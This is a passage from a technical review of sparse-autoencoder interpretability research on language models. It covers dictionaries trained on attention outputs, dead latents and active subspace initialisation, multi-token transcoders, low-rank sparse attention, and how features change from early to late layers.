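They then tested the idea without using the dictionary. While running the model on the original prompt, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt. The altered prompt had different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name. Only whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and" stayed the same. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 100% is the original difference and 0% is the difference when the same outputs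 are set to zero.

In a second test, the altered prompt only replaced "and" with "alongside". This preserved 43%, or 2.3 on the same invented scale. If the signal had simply been "first name" or "second name", the change should have made little difference, because the names were still in the same order.

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal is *solely* the position relative to "and". That is a little too strong. They repeated the second test with five other replacements:

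| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

"Plus", perhaps the closest in meaning to "and", preserved the most. A related latent in layer 3 also responds to tokens that came before "or", and its strongest examples include pairs joined by "&" or a slash. The model may be recording which side of a conjunction the name was on, with "and" as the clearest case. The results of the two main tests would fit that description just as well.

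Ge and colleagues reached a similar view at about the same time, using separately trained dictionaries. They traced one prompt in each order and found that the model used the same heads for both but completely different latents. In the "John and Mary" prompt, the second "John" activates an induction latent that raises the score of "and", because "and" followed the first "John". Later heads attend to a name that comes after "and". If this is the same kind of latent that Kissane and colleagues found for that order, part of the positional signal may be a by-product of ordinary induction. Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

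The two groups also broadly agree on what happens next. Kissane and colleagues found that the latents increase attention to the name after "and" when it is the correct answer, as in "John and Mary", and reduce it when that name is wrong, as in "Mary and John". Wang and colleagues had described only the second effect, turning attention away from the repeated name. This part of Kissane and colleagues' analysis relies on dictionaries throughout, for both the residual stream and attention. Eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores they examined, over 100 prompts and for a single route through three layers. These attention results therefore have weaker support than the finding about "and", which the two replacement tests confirmed independently.

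The indirect object task suited this approach because earlier work had already located the heads and left a specific question open. Jermyn and colleagues gained less when they added attention-output dictionaries to a general method for tracing a model's computation, which had previously used only transcoders for the MLPs. The combined method showed at which layer and token attention was acting. They found it moderately useful, but less than they had expected, because the attention latents often resembled latents they already had or were easy to guess from them.

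## What limits dictionaries trained on attention outputs?

Many latents in attention-output dictionaries never activate, apparently in part because attention outputs vary mostly along a limited set of directions. Even with better training, these dictionaries would describe what information the heads moved, but not why the heads attended where they did.

### Attention outputs vary along fewer directions

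In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output has 4,096 entries, the same as the residual stream, but it need not use the whole space evenly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how evenly each site uses it. They collected 10 million activation vectors per site, subtracted the mean, and computed a singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives a share $p_k$, and the *effective rank* is

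$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If the activations vary equally along $n$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $n$. Here are two invented sites with four dimensions each:

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.0 |
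| 16, 2, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.708 | 2.0 |

The second site still varies along all four directions, so a low effective rank means that the variation is uneven, not necessarily that any dimension is empty. The measure also gives weak directions quite a lot of weight because it uses standard deviations. The first direction of the second site carries 98% of the variance, and applying the same formula to variances would give an effective rank of only 1.1.

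Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. When they kept only the strongest directions at each site in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering over 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain this gap. Removing an attention output usually raises the loss only slightly, so the unrecovered 1% is a smaller absolute loss there than on the residual stream.

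The contrast with MLP outputs holds in every other model they list, but the residual stream is less consistent. These are the effective ranks for middle layers, as a share of the full dimension:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mostly English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mostly English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
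| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mostly English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. A few directions with very large variation could cause this, as in the second invented site. Such directions might also explain why Qwen3-4B's attention dictionaries combined high explained variance with a high delta loss, and the effective rank of the model's attention outputs is consistent with that. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the residual stream's effective rank is lower still and its dictionaries did better on delta loss.

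### The role of $W_O$

The unevenness could come from the joined head outputs or from the matrix $W_O$ that multiplies them. Wang and colleagues separate the two. With $Z$ for the joined outputs, one row per token, the attention outputs are $O = ZW_O$. For any unit direction $e$ in the output space, let $v = W_O e$ and let $\hat v$ be $v$ rescaled to length one. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Oe) = \mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

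The variance of the attention outputs along a direction is the product of two factors. The first is the variance of the heads' joined outputs along the matching direction, and the second, $\lVert v \rVert^2$, is how much $W_O$ scales that variance. For example, if the joined outputs have a variance of 4 along two such directions, and $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is 1 for one and 0.01 for the other, the attention outputs have variances of 4 and 0.04.

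In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions largely follow the variation in the heads' joined outputs, while the drop among the weakest comes mainly from $W_O$. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' outputs overlap. The model has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, so they could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two heads wrote along the same directions. Overlap plausibly explains some loss of dimensions, but this reasoning gives only an upper limit, and the 60% figure can't be derived from it.

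Dictionaries trained before $W_O$, like those in Gemma Scope, may therefore have less of this problem. Wang and colleagues didn't train any there, so this is untested. Training there would not remove dead latents entirely, since Kissane and colleagues did so and still had some.

### Dead latents

Wang and colleagues then counted the dead latents in Llama Scope's dictionaries, treating a latent as dead if it never activated over 10 million tokens. Dead latents were most common at the sites with low effective rank, which were the attention outputs at every layer and the MLP outputs at the last two layers.

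They also trained their own dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B with different numbers of active latents. This table gives the share of dead latents in dictionaries with 32,768 latents:

| Site | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
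| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs do much worse at every layer and every sparsity, but effective rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one dictionary has 46% dead latents and the other has 0.3%. At an L0 of 128, the attention dictionary for layer 23 has more dead latents than the one for layer 15, even though layer 23's attention output has the higher effective rank. Wang and colleagues call low rank a "root cause" at one point, but they acknowledge in their discussion that they found a strong correlation and haven't resolved the causal mechanism.

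One plausible mechanism starts with the random initial directions of a dictionary's latents. If the activations vary mainly within 768 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 19% of its squared length in those dimensions. Some latents will happen to point closer to the active directions than others. TopK activates those latents, and a latent that is never activated gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can't improve.

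### Starting in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues' remedy, *active subspace initialisation*, changes only the starting weights:

1. Collect activation vectors from the site and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the strongest $d_{init}$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. They use 768 directions out of 4,096.
3. Give the decoder random directions, as usual.
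4. Project each direction onto the chosen subspace, replacing $d_i$ with $VV^\top d_i$.
5. Set each latent's encoder row equal to its decoder direction.
6. Train normally, leaving the latents free to move out of the subspace.

For example, if three-dimensional activations vary mainly along the first two coordinates, a latent that would have started at $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ starts at $(0.6, 0, 0)$ instead.

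On the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, this method reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,144 to 4. AuxK, a standard extra loss term that pushes dead latents back into use, left about 55. Starting in a random subspace made the results worse, so the benefit comes from matching the activations and not just from using fewer dimensions. The method barely helped on the residual stream at that layer.

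The gain in reconstruction was much smaller than the drop in dead latents. The normalised squared error fell by about 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317, compared with 0.322 for AuxK. The delta loss fell by about 6%, from 0.0084 to 0.0078. At layer 7, active subspace initialisation had a lower error than AuxK even though it left 5,308 dead latents and AuxK left only 98. The number of dead latents is therefore a better measure of wasted capacity than of dictionary quality.

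In the largest test, which used a million latents, ordinary TopK training left 87% of them dead. Active subspace initialisation reduced that share, but still left more dead latents than AuxK did. Getting below 1% required both this initialisation and *SparseAdam*, a variant of the usual optimiser, Adam. Adam sets the size of each weight's next step using running averages of its past gradients. These averages become out of date while a latent is inactive, which can cause a disruptive update when it next activates. SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and averages only when that latent is active.

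The extra latents seem to be as interpretable as the others. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each kind of dictionary, 17 from the new method and 18 from ordinary TopK got the highest score for consistency. The sample was too small to detect a moderate difference.

The method fails when training begins with many active latents and gradually reduces the number, which is how Llama Scope trained its dictionaries. Wang and colleagues observed that the latents drift out of the subspace early in training. They recommend training first on activations reduced to the main directions, then returning to the full space once L0 is near its target.

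### What moved, but not why

Fixing the dead latents would give a fuller description of the attention output, but would not explain the attention weights used to compute it. The softmax produces these weights from scores, each of which compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from an earlier one. A dictionary trained on attention outputs doesn't receive these scores because they are computed before the output.

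In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which most of the computation goes into determining where heads attend. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Information from "banana" activated a latent for plausible properties of things in the first case and a latent for discordant statements in the second. The latents at "banana" that supplied the information didn't make it clear why the outcomes differed. They differed because one group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group when it did not. An attention-output dictionary could have shown which heads were involved, but not that a comparison of colours determined where they attended.

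Jermyn and colleagues list two further drawbacks. The heads that contribute to an attention-output latent can change from prompt to prompt, and the latent's activity shows where information arrived but not where it came from. These dictionaries are still convenient because they can be trained on one token's activations at a time.

### Multi-token transcoders

Multi-token transcoders address both of those drawbacks. Each latent has an encoder row, which computes its activity $f_i(s)$ at every source token $s$, and a fixed set of weights $\ell_{ij}$, one for each head $j$ in the layer. These weights mix the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern, which carries the activity to the destination token $t$:

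$$g_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t}\Big(\sum_j \ell_{ij}\,A_{j,t,s}\Big) f_i(s)$$

The decoder then adds $g_i(t)\,d_i$ to the predicted output. Suppose a latent has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two heads, and those heads attend to "dog" with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The mixed attention is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. If the latent's activity at "dog" is 5, the mixed attention carries $0.48 \times 5 = 2.4$ to the current token.

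Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model, and many of the latents had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising inputs, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its contribution changed sign after the negation.

They also tested whether it helps to learn jointly what content moves and where it moves. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and, in interleaved steps, a second decoder that sent the SAE's latents through single heads. Training the second decoder did not change the SAE's encoder. This setup did no better than a single-head multi-token transcoder, and sometimes much worse, except at very low L0 and high error. Its latents were also substantially harder to interpret. These results suggest that a dictionary trained without information about attention may divide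 content in ways that don't match what the heads move, although this is preliminary work on one model.

Multi-token transcoders inherit their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns form. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious *attention replacement layer*, with many simple heads that would learn their own patterns. They found a few interpretable heads but couldn't overcome the training difficulties. They still think the approach could probably work.

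### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement of this general kind, called Lorsa. It predicts an attention layer's output from the vectors at its input, using thousands of small heads. Each small head $h$ reads a single number from each source token, averages those numbers with its own attention weights, and writes along one direction:

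$$z_{h,t} = \sum_{s \le t} A_{h,t,s}\,(w_{v,h} \cdot x_s), \qquad \hat{a}_t = \sum_{h \in \mathrm{TopK}} z_{h,t}\,w_{o,h}$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute at each token. The direction $w_{o,h}$ acts like a decoder direction in an SAE, but the activation comes from an attention pattern rather than from an encoder applied to the finished output. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 original heads with about 32,000 of these heads, of which 128 are active per token.

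Lorsa recovered finer versions of several known kinds of head, including induction heads for particular words. Its induction head for "you" draws almost equally on two of the original heads in Pythia-160M. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues also found heads for arithmetic. Three of them respond to the 36 in "36+62=". One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three.

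GPT-4o's explanations of Lorsa heads were about as accurate as its explanations of attention-output latents. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, lower in three, and tied in the other 15. Lorsa's advantage is instead that each unit has one attention pattern, which a researcher can trace to one set of query and key weights even when the behaviour was originally spread over several heads.

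In their main text, He and colleagues say that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, but their more detailed breakdown puts the share at about half. There, they count how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of a Lorsa head. Half need one, a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more.

He and colleagues are open about several failures:

- The small heads are not independent. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of 128 shares its query and key weights, leaving 256 distinct sets per layer. Giving each head smaller query and key vectors of its own hurt performance badly.
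- Most of the heads are inactive, as in attention-output dictionaries. Wang and colleagues later reduced this sharply with a version of active subspace initialisation that also copies the original query and key weights at the start.
- Each Lorsa covers only one layer, so it would miss any behaviour that several layers carry out together.
- Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that influence where later ones attend were unsuccessful.

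Lorsa may also use a different attention mechanism from the model's, because its loss measures only the output and doesn't require the attention patterns to match. When He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights to the model's original values, the unexplained variance was 12.4%, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned them from scratch. This slightly better fit doesn't show that the learned weights are closer to the model's own mechanism.

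### Explaining the attention scores

Since the score before the softmax is a product of two vectors, one can expand it directly. Kamath and colleagues train dictionaries on the residual stream and write the vectors at the query and key tokens as sums of active latents. With $W_{QK}$ for the head's combined query and key matrix, the score becomes

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

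Each term in the sum is an interaction between one latent at the current token and one at the earlier token. In the banana example, latents for "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the first group of heads and lowered those of the second. Kamath and colleagues checked this by weakening a "yellow" latent and strengthening a "red" one, only in the input to the heads' queries, which changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

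Kamath and colleagues considered tracing attention computations with multi-token transcoders or attention-output dictionaries, but found that errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until they dominated the results. Training on the residual stream avoids this, but makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear. The method also explains only attention scores, not the final attention weights, which depend on competition between all the earlier tokens. Errors can still obscure a trace. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers found that heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" latents there, but couldn't fully explain how the model had computed those latents.

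Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the interactions themselves. In their *QK diagonalisation*, each query latent interacts with exactly one key latent, and the training target is the head's attention pattern. With one direction per latent, they struggled to match the patterns accurately while keeping few latents active. About a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more didn't reduce the error. Lorsa also performed poorly with small query and key vectors. Both results suggest that a match between single directions often can't explain why a head attends to a token, even when a single direction can describe what the head moves.

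### Work since late 2025

OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in *complete replacement models*, which the group dates to February 2026 in its software package, *Llamascopium*. These models replace both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse units, so a trace need not treat attention as fixed. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate such traces for Qwen3-1.7B.

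Another option is to train the model further to make its attention patterns sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes for GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the influence between two latents took on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. This makes the influence much easier to trace, but the explanation applies to the modified model, and the original may work differently.

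Two papers from February 2026 look for the relevant directions without training a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds features in the space where queries and keys interact, without SAEs or probes. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* starts from the singular vectors of a head's weights. In Pythia, a small number of these vectors came to account for most of the relative attention between tokens as training progressed. Some heads showed this much less strongly, possibly because more features affect where they attend.

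## How do the features change from early layers to late ones?

The usual account, which is roughly right, is that a language model's early layers deal with words and pieces of words, its middle layers with abstract properties such as subject or tone, and its late layers with choosing the next token. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) assumes part of this, describing early layers as lexical or syntactic and deeper ones as abstract. The evidence is much stronger for the early and late layers than for the middle ones. Some of the apparent change with depth comes from how researchers trained and inspected the dictionaries.

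### Stages of inference

The most detailed version of this account comes from work that didn't use sparse autoencoders. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers from language models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured the damage. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the most likely next token. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, while most middle layers turned out to be fairly dispensable. Drawing on this and other measurements in 16 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they propose four stages:

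1. *Detokenization*. Attention gathers neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. *Feature engineering*. The model builds up properties of the text, but makes little progress towards a prediction.
3. *Prediction ensembling*. Many components together turn those properties into candidates for the next token.
4. *Residual sharpening*. The last layers suppress unlikely candidates.

For the first stage, they found that heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. For example, one head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece.

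For the second stage, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's residual stream to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but at only a little above 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is fairly weak evidence that middle layers specialise in meaning.

The evidence for the last two stages is stronger. The *logit lens* multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's final matrix $W_U$, which gives a provisional prediction of the next token. These predictions are vague in the early layers. Around the midpoint, they start to sharpen, and neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens start to appear. In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them.

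Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may contain several stages. The length of the first stage also varies between models. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who used it in 2022 for the way a model's first layers map a word of several tokens to a meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located this process by swapping activations between paired texts. In Llama 2 7B, it happens in two steps at layer 1. Across twelve models, it took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating the heads' queries and keys, and five to ten in those that add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding.

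Much of the layer-by-layer evidence from dictionaries comes from GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers and uses learned position vectors. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use rotary position encoding. GPT-2 small may still be combining tokens into words in its middle layers, while a newer model with 30 or 40 layers may finish doing so within the first few.

### Attention latents in GPT-2 small

When Kissane and colleagues inspected the top ten latents for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they also noted how the latents changed with depth:

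| Layers | What the heads' latents mostly respond to |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Single tokens, pairs of tokens, particular verbs and fragments of names, with some tracking of context |
| 4 to 9 | Grammatical and semantic groups, such as related active verbs, assertions, and phrases about reasoning, time or distance |
| 10 to 11 | Some complex concepts, such as counterfactuals and tense, then mostly grammatical adjustments and completed word pairs in layer 11 |

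This largely fits the usual account, including the return to simpler patterns at the end. But the early layers already track some long-range context, and layer 10 still has latents for complex concepts. The groups also come from a single annotator, who summarized ten latents per head and could see the layer number.

The next table sets Kissane and colleagues' interpretability ratings, from about 30 latents per layer, beside each dictionary's L0 and loss recovered:

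| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
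| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

Most of the intervals overlap, so the exact order of the layers means little. On average, the raters could interpret nearly 90% of the latents in layers 0 to 3, 77% in layers 4 to 9, and 72% in layers 10 and 11. Chance would not easily produce the drop from the early layers to the middle ones, but it could easily produce the smaller drop from middle to late.

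Neither sparsity nor width seems to explain the fall. L0 stays between 15 and 21 from layer 1 to layer 10, and the dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 score close to their neighbours despite having 49,152 latents, twice as many as the others.

It is less clear whether the fall in the share of interpretable latents means that the features become more abstract. People may find abstract features harder to name, but a dictionary that fits a layer badly would also have more latents that are hard to interpret. Layer 8 has both the lowest share of interpretable latents and the lowest loss recovered.

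Unlike attention heads in later layers, those in layer 0 can draw only on token and position embeddings, so their output is relatively simple and three active latents are enough to describe it. The 99% loss recovered may overstate the dictionary's quality, however, because this score rises when the model depends heavily on the site.

### L0 in the residual stream

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) provides a dictionary of about 25,000 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. Each dictionary is trained on the residual stream as it enters the layer, so the layer 0 dictionary covers only the embeddings, and none covers what layer 11 adds to the stream.

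| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 15 | 98.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 19 | 98.1% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 44 | 94.9% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57 | 93.1% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65 | 92.6% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 3.57 |

The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3. Bloom reports an L0 (the number of active latents) of 5 at layer 0 in the summary but 12 in the detailed results. In either case, L0 rises several-fold by layer 9 and then drops.

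It would be natural to conclude that the model represents more features at once in later layers. But Bloom used the same L1 penalty everywhere, and the residual stream's vectors get longer with depth. Suppose the vectors at one layer are $c$ times as long as those at another but otherwise identical. With decoder directions of fixed length, the latents' activities must also be $c$ times as large, so the loss becomes

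$$c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda c \sum_i f_i = c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i f_i\right)$$

Training on the longer vectors with a penalty of $\lambda$ is therefore equivalent to training on the shorter ones with a penalty of $\lambda/c$. If the vectors are four times as long, the penalty is effectively a quarter as strong, and L0 will rise even though the features are the same. Bloom acknowledged this problem after a reader pointed it out.

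A weaker penalty can't fully explain the rise in L0, because it should also improve the reconstruction, and the share of variance explained falls from 99% to 91%. Later vectors therefore also seem harder to describe with 25,000 latents, as one would expect, since more components have added to the running total. The figures don't show how much of the rise in L0 this accounts for.

Bloom also gives a few examples of latents. In layer 2, one is active on a "c" that the tokenizer has split from the start of a word, and another is active on "President" and raises the scores of presidents' first names. A layer-5 latent is active in short stretches of thanks or apology, and a layer-10 latent responds to violence and conflict. These examples match the usual account, but they are hand-picked, and the "President" latent already helps predict the next token at layer 2.

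### Where the single-word latents are

Counting latents of one well-defined type is a better test than picking examples. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for latents that respond to a single word, using the 20 tokens that activated each latent most. A latent qualified if the second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest, at least 12 of the 20 tokens were forms of the same word, and the token was a complete word rather than a fragment.

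In Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small, 364 latents passed, and 91% of them were in layer 0. This mostly follows from where the layer-0 dictionary was placed, since its input contains only each token's identity and position. Cho and colleagues, however, take the result as support for the idea that layer 0 represents each token's identity before attention mixes in information from other positions.

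In the Gemma models, the single-word latents are spread over layers 0 to 4. Gemma Scope's dictionaries are trained on the residual stream after each layer's MLP, so "layer 0" already includes a full layer of computation. The difference between GPT-2 and Gemma may therefore come partly from how the two suites number their sites.

The counts also depend heavily on the definition. Without the complete-word condition, the count for GPT-2 small rises from 364 to 4,227. In Llama Scope, the method based on activations found almost no single-word latents at any depth, while a second method, which compares decoder directions with the model's token embeddings, found 2,872 across the 32 layers. Cho and colleagues think the first method failed because Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU changed the latents' activity.

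*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar change with depth in a transformer trained on medical records instead of text, where each token stands for an event such as a laboratory test or a prescription. At layer 0, 45.7% of the latents were active on only one type of token. By layer 6, the average latent was active on about 30 types, but 92% of the latents still drew more than half their activity from one broad category, such as medication. These results support the move from single tokens to groups of related ones, though the categories are too broad to show much about how abstract the latents are.

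### Recognising tokens and predicting them

A latent that is aligned with a token could detect that token in the input or promote it as the next one. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separate the two using only the weights of the model and the dictionary. With $e_i$ for a latent's encoder row, $d_i$ for its decoder direction and $W_E$ for the model's table of token embeddings, they compute two lists of scores, one number for each token in the vocabulary:

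$$\text{recognition}_i = W_E\,e_i, \qquad \text{prediction}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

A token has a high recognition score for a latent if its embedding tends to activate the latent, and a high prediction score if the latent pushes the model towards outputting it. Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in both spelling and embedding, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. *Token-aligned* is a better name, because a latent that promotes words with related meanings, such as "dog", "puppy" and "canine", could fail the spelling condition.

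In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the first few layers meet the criterion for recognition alignment, but the share falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the layers. The share that meets the criterion for prediction alignment starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

In Gemma 2, the share is high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end with either list. Gemma uses the same table to embed tokens and to score predictions, so the two lists are hard to tell apart. Llama has separate tables. The most likely explanation is that Gemma's early latents recognise tokens and its late ones predict them, as in Llama, but the weights alone aren't enough to establish this.

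Liu and Deng chose their cutoffs from the latents at one layer of each model, so the shares are useful for comparing layers but mean little as absolute figures. The depth patterns changed little with moderately different cutoffs. Liu and Deng also tested whether token-aligned latents affect predictions by removing them one at a time from texts that activated them strongly. Removing a latent typically changed the score of its associated token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable latents without token alignment.

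*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses a layer near the end of GPT-4 because such a layer should contain many features without being specialised for next-token prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the share of prediction latents rises gradually, with no sharp boundary just before the end, so choosing a later layer means accepting more of them.

Cho and colleagues also removed single-word latents from Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. Removing one from the last quarter of the layers lowered its word's score by 0.262 on average, compared with 0.020 in the first quarter. Removing early latents disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as removing late ones.

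This fits a division between recognising words early and predicting them late, but the way the latents were chosen may have produced part of the contrast. For this experiment, the researchers chose latents whose decoder directions matched a token's embedding. In Gemma, such a direction also raises the model's score for that token as the next one. A late latent's contribution reaches the output almost unchanged, so removing it should lower that score directly. Many of the late "single-word" latents may respond to contexts in which the word is about to appear, rather than to the word itself.

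### What the middle layers do

The low share of token-aligned latents in Gemma's middle layers is only indirect evidence that these layers represent abstract properties, because a latent can also fail the test if it represents nothing recognisable or if its function is to affect attention.

Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each decoder direction affects the queries and keys of the next attention layer. These effects were largest overall in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They then removed individual latents they had selected using the weights, which changed the heads' attention far more than removing comparable latents did. So some middle-layer latents may be hard to describe as topics because they help determine where later heads attend.

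Gemma 2's attention roles also rise and fall every two layers, matching the model's alternation between heads that attend only to nearby text and heads that can attend to all of it. Llama, which has no such alternation, doesn't show this pattern. Neighbouring layers in the middle of Gemma 2 can therefore differ in ways that an early-to-late trend would miss.

Luger and colleagues' study of induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 gives more direct evidence of abstraction, since heads in the middle layers respond to looser matches than heads in the early layers.

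### Why late latents can look obscure

Researchers usually describe a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, which suits latents that recognise something in the input. A late-layer latent might instead raise the score of "of" as the next token, and be active at the end of "in spite", "the capital" and "a glass". Someone who read only those passages might see no common theme and call the latent uninterpretable, although its effect on the output is simple.

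One remedy is to describe a latent's effect on the output as well as the inputs that activate it. Liu and Deng cite a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that adds the tokens a latent's decoder direction promotes to the information used to explain it. These tokens may be uninformative for latents in the middle of the network, which mostly act through later layers. In Llama's early layers, they would miss the token detectors, which can be identified only from the inputs that activate them.

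Kissane and colleagues' raters had a list of the tokens each latent promotes as well as the passages that activate it, so a focus on inputs alone can't fully explain the low score for GPT-2 small's last attention layer. But the raters also looked for a clear pattern in those passages, so a latent with a clear output but varied inputs could still have failed.

Differences in dictionary width can also make features appear to change with depth. *GPT and Prejudice* describes one dictionary for each layer of an eight-layer model, with widths of 2,688 latents for layers 1 and 2, 3,584 for layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 for layers 6 to 8. The stated reason for the increase is that deeper layers hold more abstract and entangled features. But a wider dictionary can split a broad feature into narrower ones at any depth. If the later dictionaries contained more specialised latents, it would be impossible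 to tell whether the model or the extra width was responsible.

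## Are features in neighbouring layers the same features?

Many features in neighbouring layers are probably the same. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so most of what the stream holds after layer 7 should still be there after layer 8. So dictionaries trained at the two layers should have many latents in common, though estimates of how many depend heavily on what counts as a match.

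### Why latents need matching

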